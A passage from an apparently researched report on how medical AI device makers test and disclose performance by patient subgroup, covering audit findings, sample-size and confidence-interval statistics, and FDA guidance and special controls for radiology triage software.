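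Walston and colleagues found that company-funded and independent studies had almost the same odds of reporting subgroup results (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means equal odds). This does not suggest that companies suppress unflattering results, though the confidence interval of 0.49 to 1.92 is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Researchers with no stake in a product also tend to leave subgroup results out. They may have too few patients in each group for a useful estimate, or they may never have considered sex or age part of the question.

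Evidence on other products is similarly patchy. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 eye-imaging products available in Europe, Australia or the United States. Patients' age and sex were reported for about half of the test datasets, and ethnicity for 21%. Seven products had no published evidence of performance. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 products, which received between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. The four products with no scientific publications were the least transparent. Annalise.ai, whose chest X-ray software did well on patients without drains, had the second-highest score, at 56.4%.

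Prospective trials add very little information about subgroups. Of the 34 trials that Lunde and colleagues linked to authorised devices, five had an analysis by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. Nine trials had any subgroup analysis, or one for every 150 devices. Radiology, which accounts for most of the devices (1,059), had only three trials.

This census probably misses some trials. The researchers found registrations by following links on the FDA's summary pages, and a summary written at the time of clearance cannot mention a trial that began later. They also acknowledge that manufacturers may have done studies they never made public. The census may also undercount subgroup analyses in the trials it includes. Only 12 of the 34 trials had posted results in the registry and 12 had led to a journal article, so at least ten had no public results to check for subgroup analyses.

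### What a missing result means

An audit of public documents measures disclosure, and disclosure depends on two separate decisions by the company:

share with public results = share tested by subgroup × share of those tested whose results are public

In the audit by Lin and colleagues, companies published subgroup results for 19.3% of the later devices. They might have tested subgroups for every device and published the results for about one in five, or tested only about one in five and published everything. The audit can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the share of devices tested could be anywhere from 19.3% to 100%.

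The FDA probably sees more subgroup data than the public does. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), FDA staff advise developers to record patients' demographics, disease type, lesion size and scanner make, and to include enough patients from relevant subgroups in test sets to analyze each subgroup separately. However, the article gives no figures on how often companies supply this information to reviewers.

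Better evidence comes from a study of medical devices in general. Fox-Rawlings, Gottschalk and colleagues (2018) examined 22 devices that the FDA had classed as highest-risk or novel and discussed at public meetings between 2014 and 2017. They compared the material given to the FDA's outside advisers with the agency's public reviews and the product labelling, and found subgroup analyses more often in the advisers' material. In some cases, then, a company had done the analysis and the FDA had seen it, but a doctor who read only the label would not have known about it.

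The same study also shows that unpublished files may lack full subgroup analyses. Only three of the 22 devices had full subgroup analyses for gender, race and age anywhere in the public record, including the advisers' material. A full analysis had to cover both effectiveness and safety or, for a diagnostic test, both kinds of accuracy. Most of the subgroups were too small to support a conclusion. These devices all went through premarket approval, whereas nearly all AI devices take the less demanding 510(k) route, where advisers rarely meet to discuss the evidence. The FDA's files on a typical AI device may therefore contain fewer subgroup analyses than the files on these 22.

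The rule for triage software requires labelling to summarise analyses by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment, which could fill some of the gap. Lin and colleagues report that they found nothing relevant to their audit in the instructions for use. They do not say how many sets of instructions they obtained, and they were not looking for results by disease stage, so companies may still be following the rule.

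Unpublished results may also differ from published ones. A company whose software works equally well for men and women has more reason to publish that result than a company whose software does not. If companies decide what to publish on that basis, the published results will make subgroup gaps look smaller than they are across the market. None of the auditors could check this, because only the companies and the FDA have the unpublished results.

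A hospital cannot use subgroup results that are missing from public documents, but the reason they are missing matters more to a regulator. If the FDA already has the results on file, a rule requiring companies to publish them would be fairly inexpensive to follow. If nobody has done the analysis, some companies would first need data from more patients.

### Scanners, hospitals and types of disease

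Most of the audits concentrate on sex, age and race and cover technical subgroups much less. Several teams counted how many hospitals took part in a test, but that number describes the test data more than the device's performance. For 93 of the 130 devices they reviewed, Wu and colleagues found no public information on whether testing had covered more than one site. They also trained three pneumothorax models, each at a different American hospital, and tested all three on patients in Boston. The AUCs for white and Black patients differed by 0.024 for the model trained in Boston, and by 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. Results by site would therefore be useful, because a small racial gap at the hospital where a company developed its software may be much larger elsewhere.

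The Japanese package inserts contain some of the few published results broken down by scanner maker. One insert covers a Siemens program that looks for lung nodules on CT scans and was tested on 232 cases.

| Scanner maker | Sensitivity for nodules | False alarms per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 69% | 2.9 |
| Canon | 69% | 1.3 |
| Philips | 67% | 1.5 |
| GE | 65% | 2.0 |

Sensitivity varies by only 4 points, which could easily be chance with so few cases. But the program raised more than twice as many false alarms on Siemens scanners as on Canon scanners, while finding the same share of nodules. The images came from five American institutions and two public databases, so the difference may be due to the patients or scanning methods at particular hospitals rather than the machines. A hospital with Siemens scanners would still want to know about it before buying, and a breakdown of sensitivity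 alone would not have shown it.

The other two inserts with results by scanner maker are for chest X-ray programs from the Japanese company LPIXEL. One program detected 61.4% of abnormal findings on Konica images and 67.3% on Fujifilm images. Most of the 20 inserts gave no breakdown of the patients, although several companies reported results separately for more and less experienced doctors. For example, a program for checking fetal hearts raised residents' sensitivity from 63.2% to 68.6% and specialists' from 78.5% to 83.0%. Companies can evidently report results by group when they consider the groups relevant.

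None of the nine reviews counted how many manufacturers publish results by subclass, such as small and large pneumothoraces. Walston and colleagues considered only sex, age and race or ethnicity. Lin and colleagues included other factors and found body mass index reported for five devices, diabetes for one and skin tone for one. Salih and colleagues counted results for clinical and demographic groups together. The closest result in the Japanese inserts is for a Konica Minolta program that detected 84% of nodules and masses and 85% of infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung), but these are different findings, not forms of one disease.

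As a result, a device can do well in these audits while its most important weakness goes unreported. Qure.ai's summary would count as disclosing subgroup performance because it gives results by sex and age, but not by pneumothorax size. The model that relied on chest drains could have passed in the same way. Auditors have a practical reason for leaving subclasses out. They can look for sex and age in any summary, but the subclasses that matter differ by disease, so specialists would have to list them for each condition before anyone began reading the summaries.

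## How many patients a subgroup result needs

Even with an agreed list of subclasses, a company would need enough patients in each one to get a useful measurement. Qure.ai measured sensitivity on 201 patients with pneumothorax, with a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. If half of them were men and half women, the margin for each sex would be about 4.5 points. If they were split equally into four age bands, the margin for each band would be more than 6 points.

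### The margin of error for one subgroup

Suppose a device's true sensitivity in a subgroup is p, and testers run it on n diseased patients from that subgroup. The share it flags will vary from one test to the next, with a standard deviation (the standard error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of tests will give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Testers who want a margin of w therefore set w = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) and solve for n:

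n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 138.3, so the subgroup needs 139 diseased patients. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of patients needed because it assumes the results follow a symmetrical bell curve. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, used exact probabilities and found that the same target requires 158 diseased patients. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which advises on evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, also gives 158. The table compares its figures with those from the simple formula.

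| Expected sensitivity | Margin of 5 points: formula | Margin of 5 points: G6PD advice | Margin of 3 points: formula | Margin of 3 points: G6PD advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 264 | 683 | 715 |
| 90% | 139 | 158 | 385 | 417 |
| 95% | 73 | 94 | 203 | 238 |

These are all numbers of diseased patients. If testers enrol patients as they arrive, they must divide the number they need by the prevalence of the disease to get the total to enrol, a step that *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* attributes to Buderer. At 1% prevalence, finding 139 diseased patients takes about 13,900 consecutive patients from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, that takes about 139,000 consecutive hospital patients. For a subclass of the disease, testers divide by the subclass's share of cases. If a fifth of pneumothoraces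 are small, they need 695 pneumothoraces to get 139 small ones.

The largest sample in Bujang's tables is 26,580 patients, which is the number needed to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within 2.5 percentage points when 5% of patients have the condition. Bujang advises against recruiting that many people only to confirm that a test is mediocre.

Measuring specificity takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity because most patients do not have the disease. Bissoto and colleagues had 1,164 chest X-rays from Black patients, and their margin of error was 2 points for specificity but 6 points for sensitivity. A company with too few diseased patients to report sensitivity by scanner make could therefore still report the false alarm rate for each make.

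The right number also depends on what the company wants to report. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many studies testing a model on new data are too small. They say a common rule of thumb, at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, is only a starting point. For a model that predicts which Covid-19 patients will deteriorate, they calculated that estimating the AUC with a margin of error of 0.05 would require 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorated. Checking that the predicted risks matched the actual ones would require 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorated. A company that wanted to report both results for every subgroup would need the larger number of patients in each.

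### When a subgroup has ten patients

Suppose a device flags 8 of the 10 diseased patients in a subgroup. The simple formula gives a margin of 25 points, so the interval would run from 55% to an impossible 105%. Sutariya and Petersen, whose *meval* toolbox is free software for comparing a model's results across groups, use the Wilson interval for such proportions. It includes every true sensitivity that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, with the standard error calculated from that true sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 49%, the standard error would be 15.8 points, and the observed 80% would be just within the limit. At 94%, the standard error is smaller, and 80% is again just within the limit. Eight detections in 10 cases are therefore compatible with any sensitivity from 49% to 94%.

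A perfect score is not much more informative. If the device flagged all 10 patients, the interval would still go down to 72%.

*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* reports small-subgroup results for a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. The model was right about all four patients aged 40 or over, but the Wilson interval for that accuracy runs from 51% to 100%. Only two of the 22 patients under 16 did not respond. The model gave those two higher scores than the other 20, so its AUC was 1.00, but neither score reached the threshold, so its sensitivity was zero. The researchers warned that groups this small could not support conclusions about fairness.

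### Comparing two subgroups

Showing that a device performs worse in one subgroup than in another takes more patients, because both results are uncertain. The usual calculation fixes two risks. Testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. For true sensitivities p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of diseased patients in each group is:

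n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Comparing 90% with 80% requires an n of about 199 in each group. This rises to about 686 when comparing 90% with 85%, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

*A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports separate sample-size calculations for three triage groups. The study compared how often women were called back for more tests before and after a clinic network introduced AI. The researchers needed 2,046 exams from each period in one group, where they expected a change of 3.2 percentage points, and 7,291 in another, where they expected a change of only 1.6. Every group had more than 12,000 exams per period, but few companies have a test set that large.

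Smaller tests often miss real gaps. If a device's true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, a test with 50 diseased patients in each group would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference between men and women" in such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the device works equally well for both.

### Many subgroups at once

When there is no true difference, a comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

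The lowest result in a long table is also likely to understate how well the device works in that subgroup. Suppose a device has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of 20 subgroups, and the company tests it on 20 diseased patients from each. More often than not, at least one subgroup will have a measured sensitivity of 75% or lower. A buyer who reads only that result would wrongly conclude that the device performs poorly in that subgroup.

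Combining characteristics makes both problems worse. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and three scanner makes produce 2 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 150 combinations. At 139 diseased patients per combination, a company would need 20,850, and more in practice because some combinations are rare. Qure.ai's 201 pneumothoraces would provide an average of about 1.3 per combination.

Subgroups in real datasets shrink just as quickly. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than 10 patients.

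A minimum sample size calculated for all patients together does not ensure that each subgroup has enough patients. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, the recommended minimum for developing a kidney injury model was 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients but only 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examined 158 subgroups in about 50,650 intensive care admissions. It measured how much two models for predicting death disagreed in each subgroup, rather than how well one model performed, but it had the same shortage of patients. Three-quarters of the subgroups defined by one characteristic were large enough for a reliable comparison, compared with 31% of those that combined two characteristics and none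 of those that combined three.

Standard statistical methods also became unreliable in the smallest groups. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real disagreement, Adu Bonsu's procedure still detected one 61% of the time. The ranking of subgroups was unstable too. A vulnerability score from one part of the data was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with the size of the disagreement in another part. The score also included death rates, so the two rankings would not have matched perfectly even with unlimited data, but a correlation this low gives no reason to trust the order.

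### Choosing a metric that allows comparison

Adding patients will not make results comparable between groups if the metric changes with the make-up of the group. Suppose a device has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in each of two groups, but the disease is ten times as common in one of them.

| Metric | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
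| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 64% | 14% |
| F1 score (combines precision and sensitivity) | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients and specificity only from healthy ones, so neither depends on how common the disease is. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is lower in the second group because that group has fewer diseased patients to flag correctly and slightly more healthy ones to flag by mistake. A patient or doctor who has just seen a flag needs to know the precision, but a difference in precision does not show that the software works worse in one group.

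Sutariya and Petersen include an adjusted measure called precision gain:

precision gain = (precision − prevalence) / ((1 − prevalence) × precision)

It comes to 0.94 in both groups above. They also warn about the expected calibration error, a common measure of how well predicted risks match actual ones. To calculate it, a tester sorts patients into bands of predicted risk and averages the gaps between the predicted and observed rates, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative. Chance produces larger gaps in smaller groups, and positive and negative gaps can't cancel out. A minority group can therefore look worse calibrated just because it is small.

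In a test of the toolbox on a skin cancer model, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but the AUC did not. The differences in accuracy apparently came mostly from how common cancer was in each subgroup.

If the groups differ in severity, testers can match them by weighting patients, as Pfohl and colleagues suggest, but this makes the result less precise. Suppose half of 100 women with a pneumothorax have a large one, compared with 80% of men. To match the men, a tester would count each woman with a large pneumothorax 1.6 times and each woman with a small one 0.4 times. The weighted result would be about as precise as an unweighted result from 74 women.

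### Naming the subgroups first

The simplest remedy is to choose a short list of subgroups before anyone sees the results. With five comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Companies can also report each characteristic separately. In the example with 150 cells, this reduces the number of results to 2 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 15, but a problem confined to older women on one make of scanner could go unnoticed.

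A fixed list can also miss problems like the chest drains in ChestX-ray14, which a radiologist noticed only by reviewing a model's mistakes. Testers should be free to look for such patterns, but they need to label any they find as found afterwards and confirm them on new patients.

Testers can also demand stronger evidence for each difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each one must pass at 0.25%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which sorts the results from strongest to weakest. The strongest must pass at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% and detects at least as many real differences as the Bonferroni correction.

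Either way, the chance of missing a real gap rises. At a 0.25% significance threshold, detecting a difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity with 80% power takes about 379 diseased patients in each group instead of 199. If the company has only 199 in each group, power falls to about 41%. A strict correction makes sense before someone publicly declares that a product fails a group, but a hospital deciding which patients' scans to check more carefully might prefer a few false alarms to missing a real gap.

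The toolbox also reduces the number of tests by comparing each group with its opposite instead of with every other group. For 150 groups, that takes 150 comparisons instead of 11,175. But the opposite of women under 25 is men aged 25 or over, so a gap between them could come from sex, age or both.

### Adding rare cases

A company can avoid testing 13,900 consecutive patients by searching hospital archives for known cases, which is called enrichment. Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set this way, sampling 35 positive images, or as many as existed, for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. The set has only 1,757 images. With 35 cases, a sensitivity of 90% still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

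Enrichment distorts the overall figure unless the testers correct for it. The hypothetical tool that detects 98% of large pneumothoraces and 80% of small ones has an overall sensitivity of 94.4% when a fifth of cases are small. In a test set with 150 of each, its sensitivity would be 89%. The testers can recover the correct figure if they know the real shares of large and small cases and weight the two results accordingly. Enrichment also inflates precision, as in Qure.ai's test.

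How the testers find the extra cases matters even more. If they search radiologists' reports, they will miss the faintest pneumothoraces, so the device's sensitivity for small ones will look too high, and weighting cannot correct for the missing cases. The testers could partly avoid this by looking for patients whose pneumothorax showed up on a later CT scan.

### Borrowing from other subgroups

Shrinkage moves the result for a small subgroup towards the average of all subgroups, on the assumption that an extreme result from few patients is probably partly luck. In one standard version, the estimate is:

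average + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (subgroup result − average)

Here σ² is the variance due to chance in that subgroup's result, and τ² is the variance of the true sensitivities between subgroups, which the tester estimates from the data. Suppose the average is 90% and the true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points. A result of 8 in 10 then moves toward the average, to about 88%. A result of 80 in 100 moves less, to about 83%, because it is much less likely to be due to chance.

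Herlihy and colleagues tested a more elaborate method that also uses data from groups that share one characteristic with the group being measured, such as other women or other patients over 80. They drew repeated samples of 5,000 from nearly 74,000 hospital admissions and compared each estimate with the result in the full data. Their method and two simpler forms of shrinkage were much more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer.

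The confidence intervals improved less, narrowing by up to 20%, about as much as they would with 56% more patients. That is useful, but an interval of 45 points would still be 36 points wide. For missed cases, the intervals remained so wide that Herlihy and colleagues considered the comparison inconclusive and warned against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) got similar gains by modelling the scores that patients in different groups receive. When characteristics interacted to affect the scores and their model left those interactions out, its estimates were worse than the ordinary ones, even for some large groups. A check on held-out data revealed the problem, and they advise using the ordinary estimate when that check fails. Their intervals were also slightly too narrow, and Herlihy and colleagues found the same method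 clearly overconfident in their own test.

Shrinkage is most dangerous for the patients subgroup reporting is meant to protect. If the device in the example detected only 4 of 10 cases in a rare subclass, the formula would raise the estimate from 40% to 79%. A company that uses shrinkage should therefore publish the original counts beside the adjusted figure.

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) creates artificial records for sparse combinations. In a test on census data, this gave more accurate results than the available real records, which included fewer than 100 people for many combinations. But the realism of artificial X-rays of small pneumothoraces depends on the program that generates them, which also needs real examples to learn from.

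### Pooling hospitals

Several hospitals can pool their patients to reach a number that none could reach alone. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes how the developers of the Covid-19 deterioration model did this with 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. They left out each region in turn, built the model on the other eight and tested it on the omitted region. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 every time, so the combined figure of 0.76 was a fair summary of all nine regions.

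That will not always be true. Adu Bonsu's score for disagreement between models ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 across 145 hospitals. Some hospitals had only about 50 patients in the test, so chance must explain part of the spread. Patients at one hospital also share its scanners and staff, so 140 patients from ten hospitals are less informative than 140 from 140 hospitals. Whoever pools the data should report the variation between hospitals as well as the average.

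### Intervals or a pass mark

A regulator or buyer could instead set a minimum performance level and require every subgroup to reach it. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the usual approach for judging a test as a whole. Researchers choose minimum values for sensitivity and specificity in advance, and the test succeeds only if it exceeds both.

Applying this rule to every subgroup would fail many good devices. Suppose the lower end of the confidence interval has to be above 80%, and a device's true sensitivity is 90% in every subgroup. With 108 diseased patients in a subgroup, the device has an 80% chance of passing there. If it has to pass in ten separate subgroups of that size, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 193 diseased patients in each subgroup. If the rule used only the estimate,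 bad devices could pass by luck.

Publishing intervals without a pass mark avoids this problem, but then each buyer has to decide what is acceptable. A hospital might accept a lower limit of 75% for a tool that only reorders a worklist, but not for one that clears scans without a radiologist.

### Do noisy figures mislead?

Critics of subgroup reporting can reasonably object that many of the figures would be mostly noise. Suppose two devices both detect 90% of cases in a subgroup, and each company tests its device on 10 patients from that subgroup who have the disease. About a quarter of the time, the published sensitivities would differ by 20 percentage points or more, and a hospital might choose between the products on that basis. Most of the subgroups that Fox-Rawlings and colleagues reviewed were too small to support a conclusion.

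The objection is persuasive against bare percentages and against ranking products by their worst subgroup. It is much weaker against reporting "8 of 10 detected, 95% interval 49% to 94%", because a buyer can see from this that the company has barely tested the device on these patients. Without it, the buyer would probably assume, on equally thin evidence, that the overall sensitivity applied to them too. Herlihy and colleagues describe it as common practice to leave out small groups or merge them into "other", which hides how little anyone knows about them.

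An interval is useful only to readers who understand it, and some buyers will look only at the 80%. For very small groups, a company could report the counts and the interval without the percentage.

A rule also has to avoid rewarding small tests. If companies only had to show "no significant difference" between subgroups, the easiest way to comply would be to test few patients. A device with a true sensitivity of 90% in one group and 80% in the other would pass about 71% of the time with 50 diseased patients per group, but 20% of the time with 199. If buyers instead look at the lower end of each subgroup's confidence interval, a company can improve its published result by testing more patients.

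## What regulators ask for

The FDA's most detailed advice on subgroup results is in draft guidance that companies don't have to follow. The agency's binding rules are much shorter and apply only to particular types of device, including the chest X-ray triage tools from Qure.ai and Milvue.

In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, while "must" normally refers to a duty in a statute or regulation. A company can take a different approach if it still meets the law. But FDA reviewers can ask for more information before they decide on an application, and a company that has ignored the guidance will probably have to explain why.

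### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI devices on all three routes to market. The agency explains that if a company evaluates a device only on the total population, acceptable results in some subgroups may hide worse results in others. It considers AI devices particularly susceptible to this because a model can learn a pattern in its training data that has nothing to do with the disease. For example, if every melanoma photograph includes a ruler, the model may learn to detect rulers. The chest drains in ChestX-ray14 caused a similar problem.

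The FDA recommends that companies write a subgroup analysis plan before they run the test. The plan should generally cover patients' sex, age, race and ethnicity, "disease variables", the hospital site and the equipment that collected the data. Where relevant, it should also cover the user's skill and the device's settings.

This list includes subclasses, demographic subgroups and technical subgroups, so it is broader than the lists most auditors used. However, the term "disease variables" is vague. Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA mentions severity and subtype, which would cover the size of a pneumothorax. A chest drain is a treatment, so a company might leave it out unless someone recognised it as one of the "other relevant confounding factors" that also belong in the plan.

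The agency also wants to know how well the test patients represent the people who will use the device. It advises companies to take test data from sites that did not supply training data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. A company without demographic information can still apply, but it should explain why the information is missing, why the evaluation is sound without it, and how it has controlled the resulting risks.

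### Enough patients for a claim

If a company makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, the FDA recommends that it test enough patients to give the analysis adequate power and that the result be statistically significant. Otherwise, the FDA recommends only that the company try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup".

The FDA doesn't define "reasonable", so one company might aim for 139 diseased patients, which gives a 5-point margin of error, and another might settle for ten.

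Regulators have a good argument for holding companies to a stricter standard when they make claims about a subgroup. A false claim can mislead buyers, and requiring full statistical power in every subgroup could make testing prohibitively expensive. But the evidence may then be weakest for the subgroups that most concern a hospital. A company that suspects its software detects small pneumothoraces poorly can avoid the stricter standard by making no claim about them.

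Statistical significance has to be tested differently for different claims, which the AI draft does not explain. A company can support a claim that its tool detects more than 80% of pneumothoraces in women by showing that the whole confidence interval is above 80%. To support a claim that the tool works equally well in women and men, it would have to show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within an acceptable margin, as the FDA proposes for pulse oximeters.

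### Images that the software rejects

Some programs check the quality of each image and reject poor ones before analysis. The FDA warns that the rejected images may be the difficult cases. It describes two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. The one with the stricter quality check can appear more accurate just because it has rejected more of the difficult cases.

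A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 1,000 people with the disease photograph their skin. The stricter app rejects 200 of the photographs and detects the disease in 760 of the other 800, a sensitivity of 95%. The other app rejects only 50 and detects the disease in 855 of 950, a sensitivity of 90%. The FDA suggests checking the share of images rejected and recalculating the results as if the model had failed on every rejected image. Sensitivity then falls to 76% for the stricter app and 85.5% for the other.

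A quality check can also remove most of a subgroup from the results. If an X-ray program rejects many images from portable machines, patients too ill to stand will be underrepresented, and a table of results by age and sex would not show this. The FDA does not specifically recommend counting rejected images by subgroup, but a hospital could ask for those figures.

### What users and the public would see

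The FDA recommends that the labelling explain how the device performs in important subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site or equipment. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If the device has more than one operating point, the labelling should describe performance in each subgroup at each point. Buyers could then see differences between subgroups in sensitivity or false alarms that would not be visible from similar AUCs.

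The recommendations for the public summary are weaker. Regulations already require a summary for most authorised devices, with enough detail to explain the FDA's decision. For AI devices, the draft lists further items to include, such as the demographic characteristics of the training and test patients. Subgroup results are not on that list, so a company could include every item and still leave them out, as Milvue's summary does.

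A company on the 510(k) route can file a statement instead of a summary, promising to send safety and effectiveness information, except trade secrets and similar material, to anyone who asks in writing. A hospital that knew about this promise could request subgroup results that the company had given to the FDA.

The FDA also suggests, but doesn't require, a model card, a short standard sheet describing a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The suggested contents include known biases and patient groups that are underrepresented in the data, but not a separate table of results for each subgroup.

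### The FDA's own example

The FDA's draft ends with an invented public summary for a program that looks for "Disease X" in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The fictional test included 25,000 patients from five health systems, and 20% of the patients had the disease. The program's sensitivity was 84%.

The FDA's example is more informative than its list of recommended contents. The example includes sensitivity by race, age, ECG machine and hospital. The agency left the confidence intervals blank because the data are fictional, but readers can estimate them by assuming that 20% of each group had the disease.

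| Group | Patients | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity | Estimated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% | 80% to 86% |
| Asian | 1,575 | 315 | 83.9% | 79% to 88% |
| Two or more races | 750 | 150 | 84.1% | 77% to 89% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 81.6% | 71% to 89% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 83.6% | 59% to 95% |

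Even a test of 25,000 patients, far larger than Qure.ai's, would include only about 15 people with the disease in the smallest group. That is too few to tell whether the program misses 5% or 40% of these patients.

The example also omits results by sex, although half the patients were women, and by disease severity. Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA recommends reporting both.

For each subgroup, the example reports sensitivity and precision (which the FDA calls positive predictive value) but not specificity. Precision depends partly on how common the disease is, so differences in disease rates can distort comparisons between groups. At the second hospital, 51.4% of flags were correct, compared with 55.3% overall. If 20% of that hospital's patients had the disease, specificity there would be about 80%, below the overall figure of 83%. But a specificity of 83% and a disease rate of about 17%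 would produce the same precision. A buyer could not tell whether the program had worked less well at that hospital or a smaller share of its patients had the disease.

The fictional company's target for precision was that the lower end of the confidence interval should be at least 50%. The target applied only to the pooled result for all patients, as Qure.ai's did, and the program met it with a lower end of 54.1%. At the second hospital, the lower end would have been about 49%, so the program would have failed if every hospital had to meet the target.

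The summary includes a completed model card with the overall results but not the subgroup tables. The card includes a warning that the program's performance may be uncertain in patients under 40, who made up only 10% of the patients. It omits the finding that sensitivity and precision were lowest in patients over 79. The difference is only about two points in this example, but a hospital that read only the card would also miss a larger difference.

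### When disclosure is not enough

The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk, including one related to performance in a subpopulation, may not be enough to control it. This is especially true of a triage tool. If the tool often misses small pneumothoraces, a radiologist who has read a warning in the labelling still won't know which unflagged scans contain one.

The agency also notes that poor performance could make a device unsafe for a subgroup and affect which patients it is intended for. It could therefore authorise a device for fewer patients, for example by clearing a chest X-ray tool only for patients who can stand. This would discourage hospitals from relying on the tool for patients who are lying down, but it would also deny those patients any benefit from it, and some staff might use it on them anyway.

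The draft sets no limit on how much worse a subgroup's result may be, so FDA reviewers would have to judge each device separately. They could consider how the device is used, but a company would not know in advance whether a gap of 10 points, for example, would be acceptable. The draft guidance on pulse oximeters is more predictable because it gives numerical limits.

The FDA has been slow to finalize its AI draft guidance, so companies still have only a draft to work from. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the agency had received 48 submissions when the comment period closed in April 2025. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover every system that counts as AI or only the more advanced types. The final version was a medium priority for the 2026 fiscal year. On 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal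 2027, though Taylor describes the list as a goal for the following 12 months.

### Binding rules for radiology software

Class II devices must meet special controls, conditions the FDA writes into the regulation for each device type. Four sections of the federal rules (21 CFR 892.2060, 892.2070, 892.2080 and 892.2090) cover software that helps radiologists detect, diagnose or triage disease. Section 892.2080 applies to the products from Qure.ai and Milvue.

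All four rules require the test set to contain enough cases from important subsets for the company to estimate performance in each one, with confidence intervals. Their examples include subsets based on the patient's other diseases and on how the hospital acquired the image. The law therefore already requires makers of this software to test important subgroups, whether or not they make claims about them.

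The rules require results for each subset but do not specify how many cases are enough, so a company might argue that even a very wide interval from ten patients meets the requirement. They also set no minimum result for any subset. Their examples of subsets do not include sex, age or race, although an FDA reviewer could treat any of these as clinically relevant.

They do not require companies to publish the results either. The requirement to summarise the analyses in the labelling is also ambiguous, because it refers to how the cases were distributed. One company might report sensitivity for small and large pneumothoraces, while another reports only how many of each it tested.

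A company like Qure.ai can meet the triage rule without publishing results by pneumothorax size. This may help explain why auditors found so few subgroup results in public summaries, most of which describe radiology products.

Devices outside radiology have different special controls, and some may have none about subgroups. The FDA can add subgroup requirements when it grants a De Novo request, because it then writes the special controls for a new type of device, and later products of that type must meet them too. It could therefore introduce these requirements gradually, but this would do little for device types that already have a regulation.

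### Plans for more diverse trials

Congress has also tried to change who takes part in device studies. As the FDA notes in its AI draft, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 requires companies to submit diversity action plans for studies of certain devices. In each plan, the company sets enrollment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and explains how it will meet them.

The duty applies only to studies that start enrolling patients more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. The agency issued a draft of that guidance in June 2024.

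The plans would probably have a limited effect on AI devices. Most companies test their software on stored scans without enrolling anyone. A company that does run a prospective study could meet its enrolment goals and still publish only an overall result. Representative enrolment also means that a study includes few patients from small groups, as in the Disease X example.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

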